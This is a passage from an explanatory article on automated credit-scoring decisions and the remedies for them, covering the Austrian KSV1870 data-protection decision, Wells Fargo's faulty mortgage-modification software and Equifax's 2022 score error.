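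The fines may still help later applicants by making it expensive for companies to ignore requests. If answering one request takes half an hour and costs €30, the Hamburg company could have answered 16,400 requests for the amount it was fined. This comparison is less likely to persuade a company that expects never to be investigated.

### An energy contract that lasted a minute

The Austrian case against the scoring agency KSV1870 is more informative because both the agency and the company that used its score looked at the case again. It involved an energy contract, but the supplier bills customers after delivery, so it checks their credit much as a lender would.

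An agent applied online for a man who wanted to switch to the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier automatically welcomed him as a customer at 13:29 and cancelled the contract at 13:30, according to PPC Land's timeline. KSV1870 had given him a score of 403, on a scale where lower is better, and a letter from the supplier indicates that it automatically refused everyone with a score of 400 or more.

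| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | The supplier refuses him because of the score of 403 |
| 10 January 2024 | The supplier offers him a contract on a more expensive tariff |
| 20 March 2024 | KSV1870 checks his score by hand and changes it to 337 |
| 29 August 2024 | The campaign group noyb files a complaint for him |
| 25 September 2025 | The data protection authority decides |

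The software would have accepted him with a score of 337. But the supplier had reviewed his case ten weeks before the agency changed the score, when it was still 403. Ms Brandt would have the same problem if she went to her bank before her credit bureau. In *Unsere Wasserkraft & KSV 1870*, noyb accuses the agency and its customers of passing responsibility for individual reviews back and forth.

The new score lowered his estimated risk of a payment problem from 3.53 to 1.98 percent, and PPC Land points out that there was no obvious change in the underlying data. This suggests that the old score of 403 was wrong but doesn't prove it, because KSV1870 set the new score five months later and did not rerun the old calculation. KSV1870 acted only because the man had written that he would go to court to correct false or incomplete data, and it interpreted this as a request for correction.

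#### What the authority decided

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied the SCHUFA ruling and treated a man's score from KSV1870 as an automated decision in itself. The scoring was unlawful because KSV1870 had no contract with him, he had not consented and no law permitted the decision. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from scoring him for automated decisions without his consent.

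The supplier, by contrast, was allowed to let software decide. It received between 6,000 and 10,000 applications a month. The authority calculated that checking 6,000 of them by hand, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees, and considered this unreasonable.

That calculation assumes that staff would have to check every application. Staff would have less work if the software approved most people and passed on only those it would refuse. If it would refuse 5 percent, staff would have 300 cases a month, which would take 150 hours, or slightly less than one full-time job. The authority's argument therefore justifies automated approvals much better than automated refusals.

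Both companies had to give the man a full and understandable explanation within four weeks. The authority said that KSV1870's earlier answer, that each factor could have a positive, negative or neutral effect, explained nothing, because those are the only effects a factor could have.

The authority did not order a new decision on his application. It found that the supplier had respected his right to a review because he had been able to state his case and the supplier had offered him another tariff. By then he had signed with a competitor on worse terms than he had originally applied for, but the authority did not hold the supplier responsible for that. This is hard to reconcile with its own finding that he signed elsewhere because so much time had passed. On this reading, a company can satisfy the right to review with a late and more expensive offer.

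The decision was not final, and noyb (2025) expected the companies to appeal. An appeal generally suspends the orders, including the one to explain.

#### Proving that there was a decision

The man could prove that software had refused him because no person could have checked his application in one minute, but other people have less evidence. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled in the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in 2019. A lower court had held that he was entitled to an explanation because the score could have influenced how the company treated him. The high court overturned that judgment because the right to an explanation requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect on the person, and the lower court had not established whether there was one.

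The ruling makes sense as a reading of the law, but people may need information from the company to find out whether there was a decision to explain. According to datenschutz notizen, noyb collected access requests from 2,440 people for one project and found that another agency, CRIF, had passed on more than 28,000 scores about them, an average of more than eleven per person. Someone with such a list still has to work out which scores led to a refusal or a higher price, and which had no effect.

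### Wells Fargo's faulty fee calculation

A mortgage modification changes the terms of a loan, for instance by lowering the payments, so that a borrower who has fallen behind can keep the home. Wells Fargo, a large US bank, used software to check whether borrowers qualified. From 2010, the software overstated attorneys' fees in its calculations and wrongly found some borrowers ineligible.

The bank never charged borrowers the inflated fees, so they could not have found the mistake in their bills, account statements or other records and disputed it. The bank discovered the error through an internal review.

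Wells Fargo corrected the calculation in October 2015 but did not tell investors about it until August 2018. By then it had identified about 625 customers to whom it had wrongly refused or failed to offer a modification, and it had completed foreclosures on about 400 of them. The bank set aside $8 million for the whole group, an average of $12,800 per customer.

Three months later the numbers rose to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, after Wells Fargo widened its search and found related errors in the maximum fees the software allowed. Those errors could have affected cases until April 2018. The first review had missed more than a quarter of the affected customers because it searched for one mistake rather than for everyone with an inflated fee. The CFPB later put the number of wrongly denied modifications in the thousands. In its December 2022 order, which also covered car loans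 and bank accounts, the CFPB found that the bank had known of the problem for years before dealing with it.

The bank could still offer a new modification to borrowers who had kept their homes, but those who had lost them could get only compensation. Average compensation of $12,800 might cover a move and several months' rent, but not the years of payments that went into the home. Some borrowers later got more through a class action.

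Before each foreclosure sale, an employee could have compared the fee in the software with the actual legal bills. The check would have taken minutes and probably exposed the error in one of the first cases.

### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores from 17 March to 6 April 2022 because of a coding error on one of its older servers. It said publicly in August that the scores of fewer than 300,000 people had moved by 25 points or more, and that the error had not affected their credit reports.

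That last point was intended to reassure people, but it also meant they could not discover the problem, because anyone who ordered their report after a refusal would have seen correct data. Ms Brandt can at least find the old debt in her file, whereas these applicants would have had to know what score the correct data should have produced.

Equifax could recalculate the scores, but it couldn't tell which loan decisions had been wrong. If a bank refuses everyone below 600, a score that is 25 points too low wrongly rejects only people whose correct score is between 600 and 624. For someone with a correct score of 700, the same error might raise the interest rate or make no difference. Each lender therefore had to find the applications it had decided with the faulty scores and run them again with the corrected ones.

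A woman in Florida said in a lawsuit that a lender had refused her a car loan because an error had lowered her credit score by about 130 points. She had expected to pay $350 a month, but she bought a car with a different loan that cost $252 every two weeks, or about $546 a month. She had been paying for months by the time Equifax spoke publicly about the error, so approving her original application would no longer have been enough to undo the harm.

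In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million over the faulty scores and its handling of disputes. The order required changes at Equifax but could not reopen the lenders' decisions, because the lenders were not part of the case.

### Who is missing from these records

Regulators' complaint records leave out people who never object and many whose problem a company solved quickly. Suppose 100 wrongly refused applicants object, and lenders change 80 of the decisions after a phone call or a letter. If the other 20 applicants go to a regulator and five succeed, the regulator's records will show five successes in 20 complaints and omit the 80 decisions that lenders changed.

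The regulator would report a success rate of 25 percent, even though 85 percent of the people who objected got a new decision. This would make companies seem less willing to reconsider decisions than they are.

Enforcement cases are even less typical. The Austrian man had an agent's record of the times, and he was represented by noyb, a campaign group that chooses cases partly for their effect on others. The customers in Berlin and Hamburg had good credit, so their refusals looked strange. A person with an average income and one old default might have accepted an unexplained refusal as normal.

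Large failures are easier to discover at companies that keep good records. Wells Fargo and Equifax could count the people they had affected because they still had enough data to repeat the calculations. A lender that had deleted its inputs and old software might have made the same mistake and been unable to identify any of the customers it harmed.
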